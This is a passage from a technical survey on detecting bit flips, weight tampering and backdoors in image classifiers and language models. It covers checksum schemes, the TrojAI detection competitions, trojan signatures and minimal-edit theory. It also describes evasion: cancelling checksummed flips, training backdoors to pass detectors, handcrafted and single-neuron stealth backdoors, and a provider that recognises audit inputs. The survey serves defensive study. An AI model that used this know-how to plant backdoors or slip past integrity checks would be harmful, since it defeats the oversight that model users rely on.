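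Sensitive samples have detected changes less reliably in later tests. In a comparison in *PublicCheck* (2022), ten sensitive samples did not reach a detection rate of 100%. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on 270 altered image classifiers, some with flipped bits and others with backdoors, pruning, fine-tuning or rounded weights. On average, sensitive samples changed label only 5.9 percentage points more often than ordinary images, compared with 42.3 points for inputs near steep decision boundaries. A likely reason is that raising S makes the scores more responsive without bringing the top two closer together. These averages cover all six kinds of alteration, so they do not show how well either method detects bit flips alone.

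Hoque and colleagues also found that a dishonest provider can often recognise such test inputs and answer them with the original model, so the method is better suited to detecting faults and outside tampering.

For language models, the equivalent of a boundary is a prompt after which two tokens (words or word fragments) are almost equally likely to come next. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a team that includes Le Merrer and Trédan, search for such prompts by sending random inputs several times and keeping those that give varying answers. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, as low as possible. If two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂ are exactly tied, their general formula for the strength of the evidence reduces to

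SNR² = (1/4τ²) × (rate of change of z₁ − z₂)²

where τ is the temperature and the rate is taken along the direction in which the weights move. As τ approaches zero, the evidence grows without limit unless the rate is zero. A change that raises both scores equally preserves the tie and goes unnoticed, while one that raises only z₁ breaks it. Chauvin and colleagues show that a random change almost never preserves the tie, but this does not cover an adaptive attacker, whose changes are not random.

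Even an unaltered model gives varying answers to these prompts, so the test has to compare how often each token appears. The test performed about as well as methods that need token probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method that uses only text. When a service reveals probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that an arbitrary one-token prompt can expose a single step of fine-tuning. Such a step is small but usually changes a great many weights.

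The best evidence on single bit flips covers the case where an operator can read the model's output numbers directly. In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) ran ten language models on a fixed test input, compared the final layer's output with a stored copy, and treated any difference as an alarm. They flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model. With a one-token input, they detected between 8% and 48% of the flips, depending on the model. With 200 tokens they detected between 91.1% and 99.8%, and with 1,000 tokens at least 96.8%. A longer input probably helps because it sends more varied numbers through each weight.

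Most of these detected changes must have left the weight in range. In FP16, 11 of the 16 bits are sign or fraction bits, and flipping one of them nearly always leaves the weight in range. For the FP16 version of Llama 3.2 3B, the 200-token input detected 95.1% of all flips, so even if it detected every exponent flip, it must have detected at least about 93% of the sign and fraction flips. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. Running the test after every prompt increased the response time by between 1% and 7.7%.

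### Checksums over groups of weights

A checksum avoids the problem of inactive neurons because it reads the weights directly. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, divide each layer's INT8 weights into groups, add up each group and store two bits derived from the total M:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2  S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Suppose a group contains 5, 20, −3 and 10. Its total is 32, so both stored bits are 0. Flipping the top bit of the 5 turns it into −123 and lowers the total to −96. Dividing −96 by 128 or by 256 and rounding down gives −1, which is odd, so both recomputed bits are 1 and the machine raises an alarm.

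The checksum works the same way whether or not −123 lies within the layer's original range, because it compares the group's total only with that group's earlier total. A top-bit flip always changes the total by 128, so it always changes S_B.

Two flips in the same group can cancel out, for example if the −3 also becomes 125. RADAR makes this hard to arrange by using a secret key to choose which weights to subtract instead of add, and by building each group from weights that are far apart in the layer.

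Li and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 100 times with the gradient search from *Bit-Flip Attack*, flipping ten bits each time. RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the ten flips. With groups of 512 weights, it needed 5.6 kilobytes of storage and increased running time by 1.8%. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard checksum that covers all the bits, needed 36.4 kilobytes and increased running time by almost 10%.

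RADAR saves space by largely ignoring the lower bits. Flipping the second-highest bit changes the total by 64, which changes S_B only about half the time, and flipping the lowest bit changes the total by 1, which RADAR nearly always misses. In ResNet-18, 8.7% of the attack's flips were below the top bit. If RADAR caught half of those and all the others, it would catch about 96%, which matches the measured rate. An attacker who avoids the top bit needs more flips, however. On the smaller ResNet-20, it took about 30 flips of second-highest bits to do as much damage as ten top-bit flips. Storing a third bit per group lets RADAR detect flips of the second-highest bit too.

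Checksums can slow language models more. When Liu and Chen added RADAR's checksums to several of them, the delay was small while the models read a prompt but varied widely between models while they generated text. A model reading a prompt uses each weight for many tokens at once, so one check of that weight serves all of them, whereas generation produces one token at a time.

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) protects every bit of a language model's weights with little overhead. It divides the weights into blocks of 256 bytes and uses a secret key to compute a 36-bit check for each. It then adjusts the lowest bits of the weights until each block satisfies its own check, so the checks need no separate storage. A later change to a block should pass the check by chance with probability 2^−36, about 1 in 69 billion. That is too rare to measure, so Qi and colleagues tested shorter checks,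 and for six types of change the pass rate followed the expected power of two.

An attacker who understands the scheme can raise the odds of passing one check up to about 500-fold. SILK therefore waits for the next block's check before using the weights, and for a 128-bit check on the whole segment before any result leaves the chip. In a hardware simulation of reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, this added 0.41% to the time and 0.2% to the data stored. Adjusting the lowest bits raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average in the 4-bit models.

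Like a file hash, SILK can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the defender embedded the checks.

### Shrinking the group that needs protection

After detecting a flip, RADAR sets the affected group of weights to zero. This brought ResNet-18 from 0.18% accuracy after ten flips back to about 61%, compared with 69.8% originally. An error-correcting code can restore the exact bits, but covering every weight takes 12% to 20% of a model's memory, according to *LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, October 2026). Their method retrains the network so that fewer weights need the code.

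They rank INT8 weights by gradient times storage step:

d_i = |∂L/∂w_i| × Δ  Δ = 128 × (largest weight in the layer)/127

Here Δ is how far a top-bit flip moves any weight in the layer. If the largest weight is 0.508, then Δ is 0.512, and a weight with a gradient of 0.2 has a score of about 0.10. Halving the largest weight halves Δ and therefore every score in the layer, even if the gradients stay the same.

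In a normal ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the 1% of weights with the highest scores account for 19.5% of the total score. LEAN retrains the network for ten passes through the data with two penalties, one on unusually large weights and one on the highest scores. The second penalty works by lowering gradients. In nine image classifiers, this retraining reduced the number of weights above the original 1% cut-off by a factor of 5 to 13, and accuracy fell by at most 0.5 percentage points.

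A weight with a lower score is not necessarily safer, because training might reduce the gradient at the current weights without reducing the damage from a large change. Rahaman and Bhunia tested this by flipping the top bits of the 1,000 highest-ranked weights in ResNet-18, one at a time, and measuring the actual rise in loss.

| Training | Weights above the original cut-off | Average rise in loss, 100 worst flips |
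|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00% | 0.031 |
| Strong penalty on high scores only | 0.35% | 0.031 |
| Penalty on large weights only | 0.13% | 0.012 |
| Both penalties (LEAN) | 0.11% | 0.009 |

The second row shows that the ranking can be manipulated, because lowering the gradients alone removed almost two thirds of the weights from the sensitive group but left the worst flips as harmful as before. Most of the real improvement came from reducing the largest weights, which also narrows the range of values an in-range attacker can use.

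Rahaman and Bhunia then asked how much error-correcting code ResNet-18 would need to lose no accuracy after 25 flips chosen by an attacker, and to withstand random errors in 6% of the protected bits. The code needed extra bits equal to 18.0% of the weight bits for the normal network and 4.8% for a LEAN version. In a separate test, the code covered only 1% of the weights. The normal network fell to 26% accuracy after 200 flips, while a more strongly penalised LEAN version kept 94% after 500 flips in two of three training runs. Without a code, both networks fell to chance accuracy within 50 flips. The researchers assumed that the code corrects every flip in the bits it covers, and did not simulate it.

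The results for language models are mixed. With a 1% code, the LEAN version of Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of 42 after 50 flips, compared with 122 for the ordinary version, but it did worse over the first 20 flips. Without a code, ten flips destroyed all three language models tested, with or without LEAN.

The ranking also depends on the examples used to compute the gradient. When an attacker tried to make two ImageNet classifiers mistake one class for another, they succeeded with 30 flips in 92% and 96% of cases despite LEAN and the code, about as often as against the normal networks. The flips changed last-layer weights that matter greatly for one of the 1,000 classes but have modest gradients when averaged over all classes, so the code did not cover those weights.

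## Weight histograms and gradient histograms in the TrojAI programme

Stored outputs and checksums help only a defender who once had the clean model. Someone who downloads a finished network from a stranger usually has no such record. The TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, looked for backdoors without one. Its test team built 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from malware classifiers with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

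The programme ran as a series of competitions called rounds. In each round, teams received a training set of models labelled clean or backdoored and used it to build a detector. They submitted the detector to NIST, which ran it on a hidden set of models.

### Backdoors from training and backdoors from editing

The test team inserted backdoors by poisoning the training data. For an image classifier, they added a trigger such as a coloured polygon to some of the images, changed the labels of those images to a target class, and trained the network on the mixture. Other triggers were filters that changed the colours of the whole image. Many triggers worked only under a condition, for example on one type of traffic sign or in one corner of it. To make the network learn the condition, the team also trained it on examples in which the trigger was present but should have no effect.

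Training of this kind changes nearly every weight a little, whereas the attacks in the earlier sections changed between one and a few hundred. The limit on how far a few edits can move a distribution does not apply to such training. The backdoored models in a round also came from similar training procedures, so their weights may differ from those of clean models in similar ways, which a detector can learn from examples. A high AUC in TrojAI is therefore poor evidence that the same detector would find a few edited weights.

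Reese and colleagues review methods that edit the weights of language models directly, such as ROME and BadEdit, but they give no detection results for edited models.

### Histograms of the weights

A team at the research institute SRI International built one detector from the weights and another from the gradients. For each layer, the first detector makes a 100-bin histogram of the weights and another of the singular values. A small neural network, trained on the labelled models, then turns the histograms from all the layers into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

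Reordering the neurons within a layer leaves both histograms unchanged. The SRI team also made the classifier ignore the order of the layers, hoping that it would then work on unfamiliar network designs. Suppose that x_i is a number computed from layer i. Up to second order, any smooth function that ignores the order of the layers has the form

f = a + b Σx_i + c Σx_i² + d (Σx_i)²

This function has four adjustable numbers, a, b, c and d, however many layers there are. A function that depends on the layers' order needs N² + N + 1 for N layers, or 13 for three layers. Having fewer numbers to learn helps when there are few labelled models. But the classifier can't distinguish an odd histogram in the first layer from one in the last, and Reese and colleagues suspect that this hurt its performance.

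The weight detector reached an AUC of 0.98 on agents trained to cross a simple grid world, but only 0.68 on image classifiers and 0.67 on networks that detect malware in PDF files. The malware networks were small enough for the team to try a version that used the raw weight matrices instead of histograms. This raised the AUC to 0.80, so the histograms had evidently discarded some useful information. The raw version was impractical for larger models because its intermediate results for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit in 24 gigabytes of memory.

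### Histograms of the gradients

SRI's second detector runs the model on a set of inputs that contain a trigger and computes the gradient of every weight for each input. It then makes the same two histograms for each layer, one of the gradients and one of their singular values. The classifier ignores the order of the inputs as well as the layers. The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.90 on the image classifiers and from 0.67 to 0.91 on the malware networks.

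The detectors in this comparison differed in two ways, because the gradient detector also received triggered inputs. A working trigger is very strong evidence because it makes a backdoored network answer wrongly, so the gradients computed against the correct label are typically large, while those of a clean network stay small. But anyone with a working trigger could find the backdoor just by checking the network's answer.

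Reese and colleagues do not explain where the triggered inputs came from, but they acknowledge that some may have failed to activate any backdoor. According to NIST's documentation of the image data, *image-classification-sep2022*, only backdoored models came with poisoned example images, and the test server withheld files that would reveal the answer. The SRI detector therefore probably had to use candidate triggers on the hidden models.

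They offer this as one reason why the gradient detector scored only 0.51, no better than guessing, on the object detection models of February 2023. They also suggest that the round's triggers were too varied to leave a consistent trace. The SRI team tried another detector, which counted how often triggered inputs made these models mistake one class of object for another, and it scored 0.76. If both detectors used the same inputs, those inputs contained evidence, and the gradient histograms did not capture it.

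### Better results from the weights alone

Other teams' results on the same rounds contradict the impression SRI's results might give that gradients reveal backdoors better than weights do. NIST's documentation places the September 2022 image classifiers in round 11, and NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), the official record of the malware dataset, places the December 2022 malware networks in round 12. Readers can match the other rounds in the table by name or by the number of training models.

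| Round | Weight histograms | Gradient histograms, triggered inputs | Weight statistics | Linear weight classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection, August 2022 | 0.88 | – | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | 0.99 |
| 12, PDF malware | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 | – |
| 13, object detection, February 2023 | – | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 14, grid-world agents | 0.98 | – | 0.99 | 1.00 |

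The detectors in the last two columns used no inputs but did better than the gradient detector on rounds 11 and 12. SRI's low scores for weights therefore came from how it summarized them, not from a lack of evidence in the weights.

A team at ICSI, a computer science institute in Berkeley, developed the detector based on weight statistics. It computes statistics such as norms and singular values for each layer, and sometimes for each channel, and passes them to a standard classifier such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Running it on all the models in round 12 took about ten minutes. Round 13 took 34 hours, because the team extracted many more features and computed the singular values of many large matrices.

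Gradients can be useful without a trigger, at least if the inspector measures how the output responds to the input instead of to the weights. Such a detector scored 0.99 on the grid-world agents using ordinary observations. Without any adjustment, it scored 0.98 on agents from a second, randomized grid world. The linear weight classifier scored 0.89 on that second world after training on labelled agents from it. On the PDF malware networks, another detector using input gradients scored 0.99, the same as the weight statistics.

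A fair comparison of weights and weight gradients would use the same classifier for both and compute the gradients on ordinary inputs. The test team came closest when it tried a gradient classifier on networks that detect Android malware. The classifier scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on backdoors made with one method of choosing the trigger. Reese and colleagues do not specify which inputs were used to compute the gradients.

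### Adding up many small shifts

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe the linear classifier in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They began with the size of the weights, expecting a backdoored network to have larger norms because it must react strongly to a small trigger. On round 11, the average norm was useless, separating clean from backdoored models with 50% accuracy. A random forest given the norm of each block of weights separately reached 64%, so the norms contained some evidence of a backdoor, but the backdoored models did not simply have larger weights.

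The linear classifier treats every weight as a separate measurement. It multiplies each weight w_k by a learned coefficient v_k, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + Σ v_k w_k

A network has too many weights to learn a coefficient for each, so Huster and colleagues first select the 25 most informative blocks of weights, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. To rank a weight, they compute the AUC using only its value as the model's score. An AUC of 0.25 is as useful as one of 0.75, because the classifier can give that weight a negative coefficient.

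Adding up weights can reveal changes that are too small to notice in any single weight. Suppose that 1,000 weights vary independently between clean models, all with the same standard deviation, and that a backdoor raises each weight by a tenth of that standard deviation. A single weight then gives an AUC of about 0.53. In the sum of all 1,000, the shifts add up to 100 times one weight's standard deviation, while the standard deviation of the sum is only about 32 times as large as one weight's (the square root of 1,000). The sums for clean and backdoored models therefore differ by more than three standard deviations on average, which gives an AUC of 0.99.

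Shifts this small would normally keep every weight in range. If half are upward and half downward, they also barely change any one model's histogram. The linear classifier can still use them because it has a separate coefficient for each weight. This is probably why it did so much better than SRI's histograms on round 11.

The selection step could easily find patterns that aren't there. Round 11 had 288 labelled models, about 96 for each of three network designs. If a design had 25 million weights that varied independently and had nothing to do with backdoors, the best 1,000 would still all have AUCs above about 0.74 or below about 0.26 by chance. A high AUC on the labelled models is therefore weak evidence of a real pattern, but the 0.99 was measured on the hidden models, where chance patterns would not help.

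### Subtracting a reference model

The test team made most of the image and language models in TrojAI by fine-tuning public pretrained networks, so the inspector can subtract the original weights and examine only the difference. Doing so raised the linear classifier's AUC from 0.97 to 0.99 on round 11. The gain was larger on the object detection models of round 10, from 0.90 to 0.96, and on the question-answering models of round 15, from 0.90 to 0.97.

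Huster and colleagues point out that subtracting the same reference weights from every model can't by itself make the two groups easier to separate with a linear formula. It helps in combination with their other adjustment, which divides each block of weights by its standard deviation. Suppose a weight was 0.500 in the reference model and is 0.503 in the suspect. If the weights in its block have a standard deviation of 0.05, dividing without subtracting gives 10.06, compared with 10.00 for the reference weight. If the typical change in the block is 0.001, subtracting first and then dividing gives 0.003 / 0.001 = 3. The classifier's input then shows that this weight moved three times as far as usual, regardless of how much fine-tuning moved the model as a whole.

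The reference model may still have mattered to the 0.97 achieved without subtraction. The fine-tuned models all inherited their weights from the same few originals, so a given weight had roughly the same function in every model of the same design, even if the inspector never looked at the original.

### Sorting the weights

Networks trained from random starting weights do not share this arrangement, so comparing them position by position is as misleading as comparing networks with reordered neurons. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the weights in each block from smallest to largest. The lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3). Each position in the sorted list then holds the same statistic for every network, such as the smallest weight or the median.

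They tested sorting on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose backdoors were designed to evade detection. These models all started from random weights. The table compares them with the fine-tuned models of round 11.

| Models | Starting weights | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers (MNIST) | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photo classifiers, 10 classes | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
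| Photo classifiers, 100 classes | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

A sorted list contains the same information as a very fine histogram. The high AUCs in the upper rows therefore show that the distribution of weight values can be enough to identify backdoored networks, if training introduced the backdoor and the inspector has labelled examples to learn from. Unlike the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the linear classifier can learn which parts of the distribution matter.

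The lower rows suggest that sorting discards useful information about position in fine-tuned models. How much it discards is uncertain, because Huster and colleagues also list a leaderboard score of 0.99 for a sorted version on round 11, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.80 and 0.81 on two of the three designs.

### An unfamiliar trigger or a different round

A detector that recognizes only the triggers in its training set would be of little use against a real attacker. Huster and colleagues tested for this problem by training 400 clothing classifiers from random weights, some clean and some with a backdoor triggered by either a checkerboard pattern or a faint watermark. They trained the detector on clean models and models with one trigger, then tested it on clean models and models with the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 without it. With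 sorting, the detector had apparently learned signs common to both kinds of backdoor, although the task and network designs were the same in training and testing.

Round 13 was a harder test because the hidden object detection models differed from the labelled ones in both general distribution and triggers. The linear classifier scored 0.52. The best detector scored 0.93 and used trigger inversion rather than statistical analysis of the weights. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave.

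Reese and colleagues also found that detectors in general were very sensitive to how the test team had trained the models, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. This is a serious problem for inspectors, who rarely know how a stranger trained a model and so can't easily build a matching set of example models.

### The row of the target class

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test that needs no labelled models. The test uses only the last layer of a classifier, where each class has its own row of weights. The network multiplies this row by the outputs z of the preceding neurons to get that class's score. In most image classifiers, these outputs are zero or positive.

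During training, an example changes the row for class i by

ΔW_i = η (y_i − p_i) z

where η is the step size, p_i is the probability that the network gives to class i, and y_i is 1 if the example's label is i and 0 otherwise. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class, so a row normally gains weight from examples of its own class and loses weight to all the others. If the attacker takes images from every class, adds a trigger and labels them all as the target class, the target's row gains weight from every class. Its average should end up unusually high.

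To decide whether the highest average is an outlier, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q, which divides the gap between the two highest values by the range of all the values:

Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose a classifier has eight classes with row averages of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. Then Q is 0.04/0.08, or 0.5. The standard threshold for eight values at 90% confidence is 0.468, so the test flags the last class as the likely target. The test compares the row averages with one another, so it can flag a row even if all its weights are within the layer's range.

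On 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from an early TrojAI round, a Q threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoors with polygon triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean models. The test was less reliable for backdoors triggered by filters that change the whole image. At a false-positive rate of 9%, it missed 16.3% of these according to the table in Fields and colleagues' paper, although they write that it missed 2%. Backdoors that used more poisoned data tended to have higher Q, so an attacker who poisons less data may be harder to catch.

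The test also failed on a backdoored network that estimated people's ages. As the theory predicts, the backdoor had raised the average of the target row and lowered the others. But the target row had started unusually low, so the increase could be seen only by comparing the network with the original. A trigger that works on only one class of image should also leave a weaker trace, because the target row then gains weight from only one additional class.

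### Models trained to pass the row test

Fields and colleagues then acted as adaptive attackers by training new traffic sign classifiers with a penalty for any gap between the average of the target row and the average of the whole layer. With a strong enough penalty, the target row was no longer an outlier. The classifiers' accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the trigger's success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%.

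The penalty left a different trace in the target row, where many weights had moved to nearly the same small negative value, offsetting the higher values of the rest. These weights are well within the normal range, but they form a narrow spike in the row's histogram. Fields and colleagues saw no such spike in any other row or in any clean model. They identified it by eye and did not build a detector for it or test whether a more careful attacker could avoid it.

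The signature also did not carry over to language models that classify computer code. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, examined nine backdoored models trained either to find defects or to recognize duplicated code. They found no clear signature in the last layer, even when they froze the pretrained weights during fine-tuning. Each model had only two classes, so Dixon's Q could not be used to compare the rows, because the gap between two values equals their range and Q is always 1.

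### How many labelled models a detector needs

The linear classifier generally needed about 50 labelled models of the same design. Round 9 provided 210 language models across nine combinations of task and design, or about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added models from the round's test set, which the programme had since released, every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77.

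Networks trained from scratch do not necessarily need more examples. For the clothing classifiers, 20 labelled models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 once the weights were sorted. But these were small networks with one task and two triggers.

Few inspectors could collect even 20 large language models as examples. TrojAI's own training sets shrank from more than 1,000 models in several early rounds to 11 and 12 in its two rounds on large language models. This was partly deliberate, to encourage detectors that work with little data. One of the more successful approaches made its own comparison set by training several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model, then compared their norms with the suspect's. Reese and colleagues report that a backdoored model differed noticeably from its students.

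### Larger models

With the dataset and type of trigger held constant, the ICSI team's weight-based detector became less accurate as model size increased. Reese and colleagues' explanation is that a backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes in a large model, but requires larger changes to individual weights in a small one.

Suppose a backdoor must raise a neuron's input by 1, and all the neurons feeding into it output 1. If the change is spread evenly over 100 connections, each weight rises by 0.01, and the weight difference has a norm of 0.1. Over 10,000 connections, each weight rises by 0.0001, and the norm is 0.01. But weights in wide layers are usually smaller and vary less between models, so the changes may not be smaller relative to normal variation. A large model's weights also have more room to change along flat directions of the loss without affecting its outputs on ordinary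 inputs.

The ICSI result has other possible explanations. Larger models give the detector more features, so it needs more labelled examples to avoid fitting chance patterns. The models also differed in design, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some designs than in others.

The difficulty of a model's task may matter as much as the model's size. A network that needs most of its capacity for its task has little room for a backdoor, so adding one should disturb the other weights more. In round 9, the linear classifier did worse on question-answering models based on RoBERTa than on those based on the simpler DistilBERT and ELECTRA. NIST gave the image classifiers in round 11 up to about 130 classes, partly to make them use more of their capacity, and this may have contributed to the AUC of 0.99. Huster and colleagues suggest that developers could make backdoors easier to find by using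 models no larger than a task requires, but they did not test this.

The programme concluded overall that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference models are available, but is much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion was arguably more successful in the later rounds, although it takes far more computation. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible text triggers to search.

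The evidence on large language models is limited, since they made up only 194 of the 19,264 models. Weight analysis may also do better when the inspector has the base model from which a suspect was fine-tuned. In one language model round, the best detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly, but the backdoors were strong, with triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. When the test team tried the top four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Weaker backdoors had much less effect in the question-answering round, lowering the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

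## Direct edits to a few neurons and to open language models

The TrojAI backdoors came from training, which changed nearly every weight a little. Someone with a finished model can instead overwrite the weights of a few neurons or a few rows of a weight matrix, leaving every other weight identical. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derived an exact formula for the smallest edit to one layer that produces a given change in the output.

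### The smallest edit that changes an output

The simplest case is a single output w·x, where x lists the inputs and w the weights. To raise this output by m, an edit d must satisfy d·x = m. Since d·x can't exceed the norm of d times the norm of x, the smallest possible edit has norm

‖d‖ = m / ‖x‖

and the edit that achieves it is d = m x / ‖x‖². For x = (3, 4), which has norm 5, the smallest edit that raises the output by 1 is (0.12, 0.16), with a norm of 0.2. Doubling the inputs would halve the edit.

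To change a classifier's answer, an edit has to overcome the margin, the lead of the top class's score over the next highest. In the last layer, the smallest edit that erases a margin γ lowers the top score by γ/2 and raises the other by γ/2. This edit has norm γ/(√2‖x‖), where x is the layer's input, or about 0.14 for a margin of 2 and an input of norm 10. An attacker who can choose a trigger that produces large inputs to the layer can therefore use a smaller edit.

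The smallest edit by norm usually changes many weights, because it moves each weight in proportion to its input. Putting the whole change into one weight takes a larger edit, which is much more likely to push that weight out of range. Rounding can erase the small changes in a spread-out edit. For example, adding 0.001 to a bfloat16 weight of 0.5 leaves it at 0.5.

A backdoor must also leave ordinary outputs unchanged, which makes the edit larger. To keep the output for some ordinary inputs exactly the same, the edit has to be orthogonal to all of them. Only x⊥, the part of x orthogonal to those inputs, then helps raise the output, so the smallest edit has norm m/‖x⊥‖. In the example with x = (3, 4), preserving the output for the input (1, 0) raises the norm from 0.2 to 0.25. Preserving it instead for (0.8, 0.6), which is nearly parallel to x, raises the norm to 0.71. A trigger that activates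 inputs the network rarely uses therefore needs a smaller edit than one that resembles ordinary data.

For a whole layer and several inputs at once, Evans and Tanner's formula is

ΔW = ΔZ X†

where the columns of X are the inputs to the layer, ΔZ is the required change in the layer's outputs, and X† is the pseudoinverse of X, a generalised inverse that also exists for matrices without an ordinary one. The rank of ΔW can't exceed the number of inputs whose outputs change. An edit for a single input therefore has only one nonzero singular value, a trace that an inspector with a trusted copy can look for in the weight difference.

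In an earlier layer, ΔZ depends on how the later layers turn that layer's outputs into scores, and the exact formula works only if those later layers can be inverted near the current values. Evans and Tanner checked it on a five-layer network that sorts points into four classes. For one point, the formula gave minimum norms between 0.421 in the first layer and 0.104 in the fourth. When they trained one layer at a time to change the point's label while penalising large edits, the smallest successful edits were 6% to 7% larger than the formula's minimum. The formula gives the smallest edit that produces one chosen set of scores, so another set that gives the same label might need a smaller edit.

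They also give a looser limit that covers edits to several layers at once:

γ ≤ √2 L ‖Δθ‖

Here Δθ is the change to all the weights, and L is the largest rate at which the scores can change with the weights. For one image in a ResNet-18 classifier, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so no edit with a norm below about 0.0032 should change the label. When the researchers pruned the network, the label changed only after the norm of the weight change reached 0.091, nearly 30 times that limit. They estimated L from very small weight changes, so the limit for this network is not a strict guarantee. The limit also applies to one image at a time, and an inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't compute it for triggered images.

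### Handcrafted backdoors in image classifiers

Before this theory existed, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited the weights of trained image classifiers by hand so that a trigger pattern in an image would make the network predict a target class. They changed weights connected to 3% to 10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer, where every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They also changed some biases, the constants added to a neuron's input, and in some networks replaced a few image filters.

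Accuracy on clean images fell by at most three percentage points. A digit classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 94% or 95%, depending on the trigger, while a face recogniser's rose from 98% to 99%. The triggers worked on at least 96% of images.

Hong and colleagues kept the altered weights within each layer's original range, so a range check would miss them. To test for subtler changes, they plotted the weight distributions of a clean network, a network backdoored through poisoned training data, and the handcrafted network with the largest share of altered weights. All three distributions looked close to normal, and the researchers concluded that an inspector would struggle to tell them apart even with knowledge of a clean model.

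The plots are weak evidence because Hong and colleagues report neither a test statistic nor the number of altered weights. If the edits changed 3% of a layer's weights, they could move the cumulative distribution by up to 0.03. In a layer of 50,000 weights, that is over three times the critical value of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Whether the actual edits moved it that far is unknown.

The replaced filters may be detectable without a trusted copy, because each one in the first layer contained the same pattern as the trigger. An inspector could look for filters shaped like a checkerboard or a solid square, but Hong and colleagues did not test this, and ordinary filters may sometimes look similar.

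Gradients on clean images probably reveal little about these edits. Hong and colleagues set the biases so that the altered neurons were mostly inactive on clean images, which makes the gradients of those neurons' weights zero or nearly zero. They did this to protect the backdoor from fine-tuning, and after five passes of it the triggers still worked on at least 88% of images.

They also measured the largest curvature of the loss. On clean images of house numbers, this was 33.9 for a handcrafted network and 30.9 for a poisoned one with the same trigger, but they give no figure for an unaltered network. On images with the trigger, the curvature was usually lower in the handcrafted networks. A detector that looks for similarly large curvature on clean and triggered images would therefore often miss handcrafted networks, even if the inspector had the trigger.

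Hong and colleagues compare finding a backdoor in a network to finding malicious code in a compiled program. They expect that some detector exists for any particular backdoored network, but that no single detector can find every backdoor.

### Rewriting a single neuron

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023), in *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks*, studied the case where an owner checks a model by running it on a secret set of validation images. The attacker changes one neuron so that it does not activate on those images but does activate on a chosen trigger image. The model's outputs on the validation images must not change at all, which is a stricter condition than preserving accuracy.

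The attacker can either add a neuron, which anyone who knows the network's layout could notice, or overwrite an existing neuron that the network barely uses. In tests on digit classifiers with 2,475 validation images, adding a neuron succeeded in all 20 attempts and overwriting one succeeded in 17. In a larger network trained on small photographs, 85 of the 128 neurons in the affected layer could each be removed on its own without changing the network's answers on 1,000 validation images.

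Wide layers were the most vulnerable. Removing the least-used neuron left the validation answers unchanged in more than 90% of digit classifiers with 400 neurons in the affected layer, and in more than 60% of those with 10. This fits the theory, in which the probability of success approaches one as the number of inputs to the neuron grows.

These experiments tested the networks' outputs, not their weight distributions, but the overwritten neuron would have been easy to find in the weights. Tyukin and colleagues gave it an outgoing weight of exactly 1 to the target class and exactly 0 to the other nine classes. Trained weights rarely have such values unless someone has pruned the network, so an inspector could search for them without a trusted copy. The researchers note that an attacker could replace the zeros with other values. The neuron also had to output 50 or more for the trigger and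 zero for the validation images, which may require unusually large incoming weights.

Their recommended defences include hashing the network while it runs and removing redundant neurons, which leaves an attacker fewer places to edit.

Backdoors can also be conspicuous in the weights when their designers focus on hiding them elsewhere. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that attacks designed to hide in the inputs or in the network's internal features still relied on a few prominent neurons.

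### Edited language models

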